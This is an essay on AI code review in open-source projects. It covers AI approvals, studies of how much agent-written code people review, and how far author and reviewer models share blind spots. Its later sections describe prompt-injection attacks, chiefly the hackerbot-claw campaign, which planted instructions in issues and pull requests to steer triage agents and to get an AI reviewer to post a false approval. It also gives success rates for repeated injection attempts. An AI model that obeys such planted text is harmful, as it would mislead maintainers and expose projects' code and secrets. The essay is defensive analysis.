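Lars Grammel, an engineer at Vercel, says the team comes to trust a particular agent and prompt after the combination has fixed a certain category of bug many times. He suggests that open source projects consider running their own agents and "not necessarily trusting the community", because this can make reviews quicker.

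That is a kind of reputation, and a better one than Kai Gritun's scattered merges, because Vercel knows its agent's instructions and can see all of the agent's failures. But as with the kernel's AI reviewer, a change of model could make the old record misleading.

Vercel has kept people in the process. Its *Building a software factory for AI SDK* says the company wanted to automate the work around the human "without removing them", with deeper human review for riskier changes. Vercel's *eve Software Factory* describes a template for other teams. One agent sorts an issue, another plans the work, and a third writes the code and runs the project's checks. A reviewer using a different company's model then compares the result with the plan and can send it back at most twice. The agents then produce a draft pull request, which a person reviews, marks ready and merges.

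Using another company's model for the review, as in GitHub's mixed reviews, should catch some mistakes that the first model would miss. But the reviewer compares the code with a plan that another agent wrote, so it may approve code that follows a bad plan.

Astro, a popular framework for building websites, has the person who reported a bug test its agents' fix. Cloudflare's *How we built a software factory to drive Astro’s GitHub issue count* explains that when the agents find a fix, they publish a preview version and post instructions for installing it. The reporter tries it in their own project, and if it works, the automation opens a pull request. According to Astro's creator, Fred Schott, this can all happen before a maintainer looks at the issue.

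I think this is one of the better ideas in this area, because the reporter has a real project where the bug occurs, which an AI reviewer and most maintainers don't. But the reporter doesn't read the code, and a fix that works for them could break something for everyone else.

Schott went further with Flue, his framework for building agents. The project automatically closes every outsider's pull request, as tldraw does, and converts it into an issue or a discussion. Outsiders can still influence what the project does, but their requests no longer include code that maintainers have to decide whether to trust.

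MacManus says such agent teams typically hand a change back to a human to merge. Agents may have done nearly everything else, but a human makes the merge, so these teams are not examples of an agent merging alone.

### The case for letting AI approve

Changes that seem unlikely to do much harm are the easiest to delegate. cubic, another AI reviewer that can approve pull requests, suggests letting it approve documentation updates, changes that only affect tests, and small configuration edits. Its approvals are off by default, and teams can try them in a "shadow mode" first. Greptile lets teams set the highest risk level its AI may approve, and it never approves changes it rates as critical.

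If a reviewer would only glance at a spelling fix and click "Approve", requiring their approval wastes a little of their time and makes the author wait. This adds up over hundreds of small changes, and a person who approves trivial changes all day may pay less attention to an important one.

In a modest example from Anthropic, a customer misunderstood some documentation, and a product manager asked Claude whether anyone was fixing it. Claude opened a pull request, Code Review found no blocking problems, and the change merged that evening. A documentation reviewer also approved it, so the example doesn't show how well the process works without a second person.

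Anthropic also reports that the team behind its coding tool merged more than twice as many pull requests in September as in June, while the share it later reverted fell by more than 40%. The lower share is encouraging, but the number of reverted changes may still have risen. If merges exactly doubled and the share fell by exactly 40%, the team would have reverted 20% more changes (2 × 0.6 = 1.2). AI reviews were also only part of a broader review process, according to Pogorelec. The figures are better evidence for using AI reviewers than for counting an AI's approval in place of a person's.

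Unpaid maintainers have a different argument. Steve Francia, the creator of Cobra, also created Afero, a file-handling library that had 55 open pull requests. In *The Maintainer's Dilemma*, he says that while writing the essay he discovered nobody had dealt with a security vulnerability reported in Afero in June 2025.

Francia used to work on the programming language Go, whose developers recently debated AI contributions. Rob Pike, one of the language's creators, recommended refusing them. Francia respects that position but thinks Go can carry on without them because Google pays people to work on the language full-time, whereas a pull request that Francia turns down just sits there.

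He lists five ways to handle a change, from a human writing it and another reviewing it to an AI writing, reviewing and merging it. He gives no example of a project where AI does all three. He then adds a sixth way, in which a human or an AI writes the change and nobody reviews it, and says this describes many of his own projects. An AI's response within a day looks much better than no review. He has decided to try AI reviews on Afero while remaining responsible for the decisions.

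I think this is a strong argument for AI reviews but a weaker one for AI approvals. Copilot's comments can help Francia work through 55 pull requests faster, whether or not its approval counts. He also writes that his AI tools couldn't tell him whether any of those changes belonged in Afero, and somebody has to decide that before merging them.

He set Jules, Google's coding agent, to work on two small projects and went on a cruise. When he got back, it had opened more than 120 pull requests that repeated about five different sets of changes. Jules had found real problems, but none of its fixes was quite right. If an AI reviewer's approval had been enough to merge them automatically, some might have gone in while he was away.

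### What a protected branch protects

Francia writes that a branch is "technically 'protected'" if he merges an AI's change himself or asks an AI to review his own. But he questions what that protection means, because the review rule exists so that a second person can catch what the first missed.

An AI reviewer can do some of that, and may even catch more bugs than a tired colleague. But a required approval has purposes besides finding bugs, so better models alone may not settle whether an AI's approval should count.

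A required approval also limits what one account can do alone. At xz, a rule requiring a second person's approval would have forced Jia Tan to get someone else to agree to each change. If an AI's approval had satisfied the rule, Tan would only have needed code that an AI reviewer didn't object to. Under the same rule, someone who hijacked an account, as may have happened in Fedora, would have the owner's access but would still need another person to approve the changes.

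Cornelißen (2026), in *Copilot darf jetzt Pull Requests freigeben*, discusses this in terms of the four-eyes principle, the rule that two people must check something important. He thinks GitHub designed Copilot's approvals better than the headlines suggest, but advises teams to talk to someone outside the development team before turning them on. That's good advice, since other people may be relying on the rule. A green tick doesn't show an open source project's users whether two people, one person or nobody read the code. To find out, they have to look up who approved each change.

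Limiting AI approvals to low-risk files helps less against an attacker than against honest mistakes. File paths are a reasonable guide to how much damage a careless change might do, but an attacker will look for the paths that get the least attention. The xz attacker hid part of the backdoor in files that looked like test data, and test files are among the first that both cubic and Anthropic suggest treating more lightly.

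None of this matters much to a project with only one maintainer, because it has no second human reviewer to lose. The maintainer can already merge anything, and requiring an AI's approval may at least delay a bad change. But an AI that only comments would give the same warnings. Counting an AI's approval also marks the change as having passed a required review, which outsiders could easily take to mean that another person had read it.

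For Ana and Ben the choice matters more. If Copilot approves Ana's changes, Ben spends less time reviewing, and the project may fix bugs sooner. But he also stops learning what has changed in half of the code he is responsible for. When something breaks while Ana is on holiday, he'll have to start by reading that code.

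## How often does a person still judge what agents submit?

Ana and Ben are invented, but researchers have tried to count how often people look at real agent-written changes, which is hard to do. In 2026, two teams studied nearly the same set of pull requests. One team found that people had commented on about 16% of them, while the other team's figures work out to about 44%.

### The data behind most of the counts

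Both teams used AIDev, the dataset also used in the April study of changes with only AI comments. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) describes 932,791 pull requests by five coding agents (OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code), collected up to 1 August 2025. Most studies use a subset of 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars (GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark). For these, AIDev also includes comments, reviews and a timeline of events.

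Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025) built the collection in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* by searching for marks that the agents leave. They found Devin by its bot account, Codex and Cursor by their branch names, Copilot by its branch names and account, and Claude Code by a line crediting Claude as co-author.

AIDev doesn't include agents that leave no such mark. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, used several kinds of evidence to look for agents in more than 180 million repositories. They estimate that counting pull requests misses 79% of the Claude Code adopters they could identify from commits. Counting commits misses almost everyone who uses Codex. Some tools leave hardly any trace in either pull requests or commits. Copilot's configuration file appeared in 92,276 projects, but fewer than 0.5% of commits showed signs of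 Copilot.

The "human" comparison groups also include pull requests written with undisclosed AI help. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) warns that such datasets label a pull request "human" based on who submitted it, not who wrote it. The paper's program could tell the five agents apart with a score of 97.2%, where 100% is perfect. But every pull request in that test came from a known agent, and telling an undisclosed agent from a person is harder than telling Codex from Devin.

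AIDev's pull requests also date from more than a year before Copilot could approve changes, and Codex wrote about 65% of those in the smaller set. The AIDev rates below mostly describe how people handled Codex's pull requests in the summer of 2025.

### Agents and people in the same projects

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues found no comments on 61% of the agents' pull requests in the smaller set and only AI comments on another 23%, which leaves the 16%.

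Those figures mean little unless we know how the same projects treat people's work, so the researchers also compared 9,616 agent-written pull requests with 5,574 human-written ones from repositories that had both. They first removed 1,044 supposedly human pull requests that came from AI agents or other bots.

| Who commented | Agent-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 28.9% | 34.5% |
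| Only AI | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| Only people | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| People and AI | 24.4% | 14.3% |

People took part in about 30% of the pull requests in both groups. Across all the projects, they had taken part in 16% of agents' pull requests, so the choice of projects mattered far more than whether an agent had written the change. The clearest difference within these projects was that people were much less likely to be the only reviewers of an agent's work than of a person's.

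The percentages are probably too low. Duma and colleagues count a pull request without comments as unreviewed, even if somebody approved it without writing anything. Their total of 39,122 comments also exactly matches the number of general discussion comments in AIDev, which stores formal verdicts and comments on lines of code separately. If they left those out, they missed a lot of reviewing. That would help explain why the other team, which counted reviews as well as comments, got 44%.

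This problem affects both columns of the table, so the comparison between them is more reliable than the figures in either one. Some of the "AI" comments may also come from ordinary bots, such as those that report test results.

### People as directors

In these projects, about 26% of people's comments on agent-written pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as "@coderabbit fix lint failure", compared with 1.6% on human-written ones. Excluding these instructions and commands to other automated systems, people wrote about 43 comments per 100 agent-written pull requests and 74 per 100 human-written ones. These counts still include remarks like "thanks", and some comments on human-written pull requests may be authors answering questions about their own code.

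An instruction to an agent can show that someone has judged the code. A maintainer who tells an agent to fix a particular function has presumably read it. But a person can also ask an agent to rerun the tests, or ask an AI reviewer for a review, without reading anything. Duma and colleagues count all of these requests as human participation.

The person instructing an agent may also have asked for the change, which makes them more like its author than an independent reviewer. Agarwal and colleagues found that agents' pull requests got less review than people's but that the gap was narrowing. The share of people's pull requests that got no review stayed about the same. Their results depended on how they classified the person instructing the agent.

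### AI reviewing AI

In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) studied pull requests that AI both wrote and reviewed. They identified 2.83 million agent-written pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026 and found an AI review on 248,641 of them, or 8.8%. The number of such cases rose from fewer than 100 in the first quarter of 2025 to more than 80,000 in the third.

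This figure is much lower than the roughly 35% of agents' pull requests that had an AI comment in the smaller AIDev set. But it covers all kinds of public projects, including many that only the owner looks at. The researchers also counted only reviewers they could identify as particular AI products, and they describe their counts as lower bounds. Automated review may already be the norm in projects that have adopted agents. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) cites a finding by He and colleagues that it has overtaken human review in those projects.

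The most common arrangement by far was Copilot reviewing its own work, on 166,442 pull requests. Codex reviewed its own work on 37,247. The most common pairing of different products was Copilot reviewing Codex, on 18,114. Other products did nearly all the AI reviews of work by Claude Code, Cursor and Google's Jules.

An AI reviewer usually commented within minutes. CodeRabbit's comments varied with the agent that had written the code. It labelled 35% of its comments on Claude Code's work as suggestions for restructuring, compared with 10.5% on Copilot's, perhaps because people use the two for different tasks. Three of the four products that reviewed both their own work and others' left about 60% more comments on their own, on average. This suggests that they did not simply approve their own work without scrutiny, though a few pull requests with many comments accounted for most of the difference.

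Selvanayagam and Ghaleb didn't measure what happened after the comments, so they can't say whether anyone fixed the code or whether a person also reviewed it. The best evidence on this comes from the older studies of AI comments, in which developers adopted only about a sixth of the suggested code.

### Do similar models miss the same bugs?

A bug reaches review only if the author didn't notice it. If the author and the reviewer run on the same model, the remaining bugs may be the ones that model is worst at noticing. The reviewer could then be good at finding bugs in general and still miss most of those in the code it reviews.

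*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) makes this argument, citing a 2025 study in which AI-written tests tended to share the same gaps, while people's mistakes varied much more. But it acknowledges that none of the studies it cites tested an AI reviewing AI-written code with nothing else to check the code against.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) came closer to testing this. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, which contained 150 planted errors. The same model then reviewed them in a new session, as did models from OpenAI and Google. Song measured the overlap between two reviews by dividing the number of errors that both found by the number that at least one found. The overlap was 52% for two reviews by the same model and 37–46% for reviews by different models.

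Reviews by the same model overlapped more than reviews by different models, but not enormously. Two reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the planted errors, while one by Claude and one by another company's model found 56.7%. The second model may have helped mainly because it was a strong reviewer, since the mixed pair didn't do significantly better than two reviews by OpenAI's GPT-5.4. On the ten pieces of code, Claude scored higher than the other companies' models, even though it had written the code.

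In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex, running GPT-5.5, solve 116 programming problems. Each then reviewed both sets of solutions without running them and submitted corrected versions. Codex had failed 33 problems. It repaired 21 of those solutions, and Claude repaired 26. Claude had failed ten problems, and each reviewer repaired three of those solutions.

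A second look by the same model was therefore useful, and a different model wasn't always better. Codex also broke 13 of Claude's correct solutions, which left Claude's work worse than before the review. In an ordinary code review, though, a person could reject a bad suggestion.

Different models can also make the same mistakes. Song cites a study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more similar errors, so having another company's model review the code may help less as models improve.

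An AI author and an AI reviewer probably share some blind spots, especially if they run on the same model, but nobody has measured how many bugs get into real projects because of this. GitHub's records show which product was used but rarely which model, and Copilot can use models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. Copilot may therefore review its own work with a different model from the one that wrote it, and two different products may use the same model.

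### Who merges and who decides

Even if AI does most of the commenting, a person might still make the final decision. In *Collaborator or Assistant?*, Chung and Hassan (2026) studied 29,585 finished pull requests from AIDev. They recorded whether a person's or a bot's account made the first commit, and which kind of account merged the change.

At least 96% of the pull requests from Cursor, Devin and Copilot were opened under agents' accounts, but nearly all of those from Codex and Claude Code were opened under people's accounts. Chung and Hassan conclude that people direct Codex and Claude Code more closely. That may be partly true, but the figures probably also reflect whose account each tool uses. The AIDev dataset includes these pull requests because they are attributed to agents, even when they come from a person's account.

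People's accounts did almost all the merging. Bots merged only 54 pull requests, or 0.24% of those merged. In 33 of these, a person had reviewed the change first, so the bot may only have carried out that person's decision. The other 21 had no recorded review, but someone may have set them to merge automatically once the tests passed, or waived the usual rule.

The logs record which account merged a change, but not who decided it was good enough, or when. If a maintainer turned on automatic merging months ago, that decision covered a whole class of changes, including some that nobody had written yet.

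Chung and Hassan treat the 21 cases as the most that agents could have decided alone. That limit holds only for bot accounts. The log shows a merge by a person if an agent merges a change through its user's account, or if a maintainer merges one because an AI reviewer found nothing wrong.

Records of reviews have a similar problem. In this study, a 30-second "looks good to me" counts the same as a careful reading, and a pull request enters the review stage as soon as somebody requests a review, even if nobody responds. By this measure, about 90% of Copilot's pull requests went to review, while 76.5% of Codex's were merged or closed without it. In 34 repositories that used tools of both kinds, some of the differences in human approval reversed, so each project's rules and habits probably explain much of the contrast.

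### Fast merges by newcomers

The 44% comes from *On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026), where the rate varied greatly with the type of account that opened the pull request. A person commented on or reviewed 98% of the merged changes that bot accounts had opened. The share was only 21% when a person had submitted work done with an agent, not counting that person's own comments. It was 80% for changes in the same projects with no detected AI involvement.

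A bot account makes it obvious that somebody should check the work. It also changes which comments count as outside feedback. A person who asks Devin for a change is not its author on GitHub, so their comments count, but they wouldn't if the same person used Codex through their own account. Part of the gap between 98% and 21% therefore comes from who the researchers treated as the author.

Some people had no code in the project before their first AI-assisted pull request. About 87% of their merged AI-assisted changes got no comments from anyone else, compared with about 60% for people who already owned code there. The newcomers' changes took an average of just over four hours to merge. This is odd because, with ordinary human-written changes, newcomers waited longer than established contributors and got more reviews.

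Many of the "newcomers" whose AI-written code was merged within hours and without comment may have been people who ran the project. Strangers can't merge their own pull requests, and the maintainers in earlier sections were not eager to merge such work for them. Khosravani and Mockus found that projects tend to adopt agents either at the very beginning or after years of development. If a project used an agent from its first week, even its founder might have had no earlier code there. Gao and colleagues also didn't connect different usernames belonging to the same person, so an existing contributor with a second username could have been counted as a newcomer. They suggest another explanation for the quick merges, that people used agents mostly for easy tasks.

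One developer in Li and colleagues' original data submitted 164 agent-written pull requests in three days, after writing 176 themselves in three years. At that rate, probably no one read each change closely, whoever owned the project.

### Projects that build AI

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) gives more recent figures for 2,135 public repositories belonging to 224 organisations that develop AI, comparing early 2024 with the nine months to June 2026. It covers only merged changes and counts a change as reviewed if a person other than its author submitted a formal review within eight weeks.

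About 80% of changes without detected AI use met this test, roughly the same as in early 2024. The rate for AI-assisted changes was usually lower, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. But the gap disappeared when the researchers gave more weight to repositories with more regular contributors. In June 2026, for example, the unweighted rates were 78.8% without detected AI use and 71.2% with it, while the weighted rates were 78.2% and 78.1%.

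The review rate depends on how repositories are weighted. Suppose two repositories each merge 100 AI-assisted changes. One has 20 contributors, who review 90 of the changes. The other has a single contributor, and outsiders review 10. The review rate is 50% if every change counts equally, but 86% if the repositories are weighted by their number of contributors. Both are correct, but the first describes the typical change, while the second mostly reflects the project where most contributors work. The real figures suggest that teams with many regular contributors review AI-assisted work about as often as other work, and that much of the unreviewed AI code is in projects with few people.

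Bodkin and colleagues separately grouped 42 accounts that had each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of this group's changes in early 2024, but the rate fell below 30% in 2026 and reached 19.8% in June. Among repositories that were active throughout the study, the rate fell only to about 40%. The researchers chose these accounts by volume and didn't check whether they used AI, though most probably did.

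These accounts' share of merged changes rose from 4.7% in early 2024 to 15.2% in the second quarter of 2026. In June, they produced nearly 40% of the changes merged without another person's review. Across all groups, the share of merged changes that someone else had reviewed fell from about 76% in early 2024 to 68% in June 2026.

For changes without detected AI use, human reviewers also wrote 54% fewer comments per thousand lines in June 2026 than in early 2024, partly because the changes got much bigger. Comments per reviewed change fell by only about a quarter, from 1.4 to 1.1. AI-assisted changes also got 1.1 comments per reviewed change, so reviewers seem to treat both kinds of change alike.

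### Less oversight, or oversight somewhere else?

The simplest explanation is that people are checking less, and both the fall from 76% to 68% and the thinner commentary support it. But reviewers in one survey say they are more careful with AI's work. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) found that 61% of the 239 practitioners surveyed wanted more evidence before approving an AI-written change. If they still had doubts at the end of a review, 44% would block an AI-written change, compared with 19% for a human-written one.

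People may exaggerate their diligence in surveys. Both findings could also be true, because reviewers may carefully check the changes they receive while other changes never reach them.

Many of the unreviewed changes probably come from trusted people working on their own projects. That would fit the weighted figures and the very fast merges, and 33 of the 42 high-volume accounts belonged to members or collaborators of a project in the study. A project with one maintainer never had a second reader, but agents have let that maintainer merge far more code that no one else has read.

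But a trusted owner's changes may still be harmful. In June, the average reviewed AI-assisted change in Bodkin and colleagues' data was about 770 lines, compared with about 600 for other changes. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can now handle routine changes and that people should concentrate on architecture, security-critical code and requirements the agents don't know about. Even on that view, it matters which changes people skip, but none of these studies sorted the unreviewed changes by how much damage a mistake could do.

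Review may also have moved to a stage that GitHub doesn't record. A developer can read an agent's code in their own editor, run it and send it back several times before opening a pull request. The pull request then needs fewer comments, and the log looks as if nobody checked the code. This surely happens often, which makes the lowest figures less worrying. Bodkin and colleagues are less reassuring about AI companies themselves, quoting an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

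Even a careful private check by the author doesn't add a second reader, though. Researchers could learn more by comparing the logs with each project's rules on approvals and automatic merging. Chung and Hassan wanted to do this, but GitHub shows a repository's protection rules only to people with administrative access.

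## What can go wrong when an outsider's message starts an agent?

Human accounts still merge nearly all of the agent-written changes that researchers have counted, but an automated job can alter a repository without a merge. Suppose Ana and Ben set up an agent to sort new issues. Anyone with a GitHub account can start the agent by opening an issue, and the agent may be able to edit files that that person can't. Two security developers at the Python Software Foundation, quoted in Slashdot's *Python Devs Document 'De-fanging Dangerous Triggers In GitHub Actions'* (2026), warn that with some triggers, "a stranger on the internet" can set off a job that might be able to read a project's secrets, including the passwords and keys it uses to publish software.

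### How a stranger borrows a project's permissions

A job that runs the code in a stranger's pull request normally gets a read-only token and none of the project's other secrets. But some jobs need more access, for example to label a pull request or post an official test result. GitHub therefore offers another trigger, pull_request_target, which gives the job access to secrets and can let it write to the repository.

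GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* explains that this trigger is safe by default because the job runs only the project's own code. It becomes dangerous when maintainers also have the job run code from an outsider's pull request, often because their tests need a secret. The outsider's code then has the project's permissions.

An AI agent can cause similar trouble without running any of the stranger's code. It has to read the stranger's text to do its work, and the maintainers' instructions are also text. If somebody puts instructions in a bug report, the agent may follow them as if they came from a maintainer. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The agents in the UK AI Security Institute's test tried prompt injection on other people's coding tools.

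Models usually resist these attempts, but an attacker can keep trying. *When an AI agent came knocking* (Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper) cites estimates that an attacker had a 21.7% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts against Anthropic's Opus 4.6, and a 40.7% chance against Sonnet 4.5. Against the smaller Haiku 4.5, the chance was 58.4% within 10 attempts.

If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the figure for Opus 4.6 would mean a success rate of about 0.24% per attempt. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts would be about 91%. Real attempts aren't independent, and newer models have replaced these three. Still, opening an issue takes almost no effort, so a low failure rate per message isn't enough to justify giving an agent broad permissions. More than 10,000 public workflows were using Anthropic's agent for GitHub when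 Hamsen and colleagues wrote.

### The hackerbot-claw campaign

In late February 2026, an account named hackerbot-claw began looking for projects whose automated jobs it could misuse. It described itself as an "autonomous security research agent", but *Hackerbot-Claw* (Cohen, 2026) calls it "autonomous or semi-autonomous". Its targets included a Microsoft AI project, security scanners from Datadog and Aqua Security, and RustPython. It also targeted awesome-go, a popular list of Go software; Akri, which belongs to the same foundation as Kubernetes; and Ambient Code, which used an AI reviewer.

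Sources disagree about how many projects it affected. Hamsen and colleagues found 16 pull requests, two issues and eight comments across nine repositories. Cohen counted 14 pull requests in six projects and confirmed that the attacker's code ran in three: Aqua's scanner Trivy, awesome-go and Akri. Sharma (2026), in *hackerbot-claw*, lists seven repositories and says in one place that the code ran in "at least 4" and in another that it ran in "at least 6".

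Four seems a safe minimum, because Datadog has confirmed that the attacker's code also ran in one of its jobs. The higher figure appears to include Microsoft's project, where Sharma's evidence was an unusually long pause in the job's log.

Even a very fast AI reviewer can't prevent damage if an automated job doesn't wait for its review. Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, has published a detailed account of an attack in which this happened. Its AI reviewer raised an alarm 33 seconds after the first malicious pull request arrived, but the automated job had already tried to run the attacker's code 16 seconds before the alarm. That attempt failed, but a second one 18 minutes later succeeded.

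The attacker used the job's permissions to add a new branch containing a harmless commit. Datadog's rules limited the damage by requiring pull requests for changes to the main branch and preventing the attacker from altering version tags. Datadog had also stopped automated jobs from creating or approving pull requests, a risk GitHub had addressed with its 2022 setting. The attack exposed no critical secrets. Datadog merged a fix about 11 hours after the first attempt. Sharma reports that the fix limited who could start the job and reduced permissions in eight workflow files.

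Two hours after the first attempt, the attacker opened two issues in the repository for Datadog's main monitoring program. Both contained instructions for an AI agent that assigns issues to teams. The agent detected the manipulation and continued its normal work. Datadog found that the attacker couldn't have reached sensitive secrets or added code to the repository even if the agent had followed the instructions.

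### An AI reviewer that refused

At Ambient Code, the attacker tried to make an AI reviewer alter the project and post a false comment approving a pull request. The reviewer, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, refused on two pull requests and warned the maintainers not to merge them.

Ambient Code had also restricted the reviewer's commands. According to Sharma, the reviewer could read pull requests and post comments but couldn't change files. If it had obeyed the outsider's message, the restriction would have protected the code but wouldn't have prevented the false comment. Such a comment can't count as a required approval by itself, but a maintainer in a hurry might believe it.

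These refusals are encouraging, but there were only a few, and the attacker's instructions weren't especially subtle. The limits on Datadog's agent are more reassuring than its refusal, because it could have done little even if it had obeyed. If an AI reviewer's approval counts toward merging a change, an attacker who manipulates the reviewer could help get harmful code merged, as well as mislead a reader.

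### The damage at Trivy

Trivy, which many organisations use to scan their software for vulnerabilities, suffered the worst damage. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) explains that attackers exploited a badly configured automated job in late February and stole a powerful access token. Sharma attributes the theft to hackerbot-claw. The attacker then made the repository private and deleted years of releases, so people who relied on those downloads could not install Trivy.

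Aqua removed the vulnerable job and restored the project. On 1 March it disclosed the incident and replaced its credentials but missed some. On 19 March, an attacker used still-valid credentials to publish a malicious version of Trivy. The attacker also redirected 76 of the 77 version tags for Trivy's GitHub scanning tool, so projects that had used the tool safely for months could run malicious code and have their secrets stolen.

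The Trivy team contained this attack within about three hours, but the attacker regained access and published more malicious files on 22 March. Aqua has since removed the malicious releases, tightened permissions and reduced its use of long-lived credentials. It found no sign that the attack had affected its commercial products.

This damage was possible because an ordinary automated job gave an outsider's code too much power, a mistake that projects had been making for years. The attacker did not need to fool an AI agent. The attacker's AI may have made such mistakes easier to find. At awesome-go, it made six attempts over 18 hours, and the first four failed.

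In *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations*, Robinson (2026) advised projects to require a maintainer's approval before running outsiders' changes, give jobs as few permissions as possible, and separate testing from publishing. The advisory came from the Open Source Security Foundation, whose parent, the Linux Foundation, was helping its projects remove malicious files. Pillar Security later reported that all the affected projects had made fixes.

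### The unauthorised Cline release

Cline is an open source coding agent. On 17 February 2026, somebody published an unauthorised version of its command-line program on npm, a site that distributes JavaScript software. According to the project's advisory, *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (GitHub Advisory Database, 2026), the publisher used a compromised token. *TeamPCP hitting supply chains, AI agents leveling up* (Maher, 2026) connects the attack to a weakness in the AI agent that sorted Cline's issues.

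Installing this version also installed OpenClaw, the software behind the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh. OpenClaw isn't malicious, and Cline's own program was otherwise unchanged, so the advisory rates the severity as low. But whoever added OpenClaw could have added something much worse.

The bad version was available for about eight hours. Likhith (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads, while Maher describes about 4,000 affected machines. The download count is safer because one machine can download a package several times. Cline published a corrected version, withdrew its support for the bad one and revoked the token. It now publishes through GitHub's automated jobs with a system that confirms where a release came from. Cline's extensions for code editors were not affected.

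Review and merge rules would not have helped once somebody had the publishing token, because the release didn't have to pass through the repository. An agent that only sorts issues doesn't need access that could lead to such a token.

### Waiting for a maintainer

One remedy is the "Approve and run" button that GitHub introduced against the cryptocurrency miners. Before clicking it, the maintainer is supposed to inspect the change, particularly any edits to the files that control automated jobs. The contributor may get no test results until someone is available to approve the run, and may have to wait again after each update. GitHub deletes jobs that have waited more than 30 days for approval.

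In July 2026, GitHub began holding some suspicious jobs in public repositories, even if the project hadn't asked it to. GitHub (2026) says a collaborator with write access must approve a held job through a logged-in web session. This could stop an attacker who has stolen a token but can't log in to the website. TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* (2026) notes that GitHub hasn't disclosed what makes a job suspicious or how often it expects false alarms. It sensibly advises maintainers not to approve unclear cases just to clear the queue, but that is hard to do in a project with hundreds of open pull requests.

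GitHub is also restricting the trigger that lets outsiders' pull requests start more powerful jobs. According to GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026), the company planned to block this trigger by default in public repositories from 2 December, a month later than first scheduled. It also planned two trial periods in November so that maintainers could see which jobs would stop working. Projects can still choose to allow the trigger, but maintainers of those that don't may have to do some labelling and sorting by hand or redesign their jobs.

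Another change separates permission to write code from permission to start jobs. By default, everyone with write access can start jobs, but GitHub's *Workflow execution protections* describes rules that let administrators limit this to particular people, roles or tools. A project could therefore let Copilot contribute code without letting it start a job. But some trusted contributors may also have to wait for a colleague to start their tests.

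None of this makes it safe to give an issue-sorting agent wide powers. The approval button for pull requests doesn't apply to issues, so a new issue can start the agent without waiting for a maintainer. Requiring a maintainer to read every issue first would remove much of the reason for having the agent. LLVM accepts that drawback and bars agents from acting without human approval.

### Agents that can read but not write

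GitHub Agentic Workflows, which became generally available in October 2026, let an agent respond automatically without giving it the power to change the repository. By default, according to GitHub, the agent works in an isolated environment with read-only tools and no access to secrets. It can propose a comment or a code change, but a separate job with limited permissions has to apply it.

Before the final job makes any changes, another check looks for signs of manipulation, leaked secrets or malicious code, according to GitHub's *Threat Detection*. Maintainers decide in advance which kinds of changes the job may make. If they allow only comments, an agent that follows a stranger's instructions might post something foolish, but it shouldn't be able to publish a release. These steps take time, and maintainers have to anticipate what the agent will need to do.

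The defaults also make these agents less available to outsiders. GitHub's *Security Best Practices* says that agent workflows triggered by pull requests don't run on changes from forks unless a project allows it. Most outsiders contribute from forks, so they wouldn't get the quick feedback that regular contributors get.

Projects can also limit what an agent reads. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* recommends that agents for reviewing and restructuring code see only material that the project has already merged. It suggests that an agent for sorting issues might ignore first-time accounts but still read reports from regular contributors.

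Keeping outsiders' messages from the agent protects it from most hostile text, but also stops it from reviewing strangers' pull requests, which is some of the work that maintainers most want help with. A newcomer with a serious bug report may have to wait for a person, while an agent answers a regular contributor within minutes. A project that struggles to attract new maintainers might reasonably accept a little more risk, provided the agent has very little power.

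### Keeping credentials away from outside text

Maintainers can also split the work into two jobs. The first reads what the stranger sent but has no access to secrets and no permission to change anything. The second has the permissions it needs but never runs the stranger's code. GitHub Security Lab warns that the second job must still treat the first job's output as untrusted, because the stranger may have influenced it.

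Hamsen and colleagues give the example of labelling pull requests. An AI agent reads a pull request's title and chooses one of three categories: new feature, bug fix or documentation. A later step checks that the answer is one of those three, and only then receives the token it needs to add the label. A stranger who manipulates the agent can get the wrong label added, but can't use the agent's answer to make any other change.

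This split works well because a program can check that the answer is one of three options without understanding the title. It works less well for a code review, where almost any text could be a legitimate answer, or for a bug fix, where somebody has to judge the code. The split also gives volunteers more automated jobs to maintain, and each handover can add a delay.

Ana and Ben could still let an agent prepare a fix from a stranger's bug report. If the agent can only propose a pull request, Ben can read the code before anything reaches the main branch. But if the project automatically merges pull requests once Copilot approves them, the stranger's message could lead to a merged change that neither Ana nor Ben has read, even if the agent has no permission to merge.
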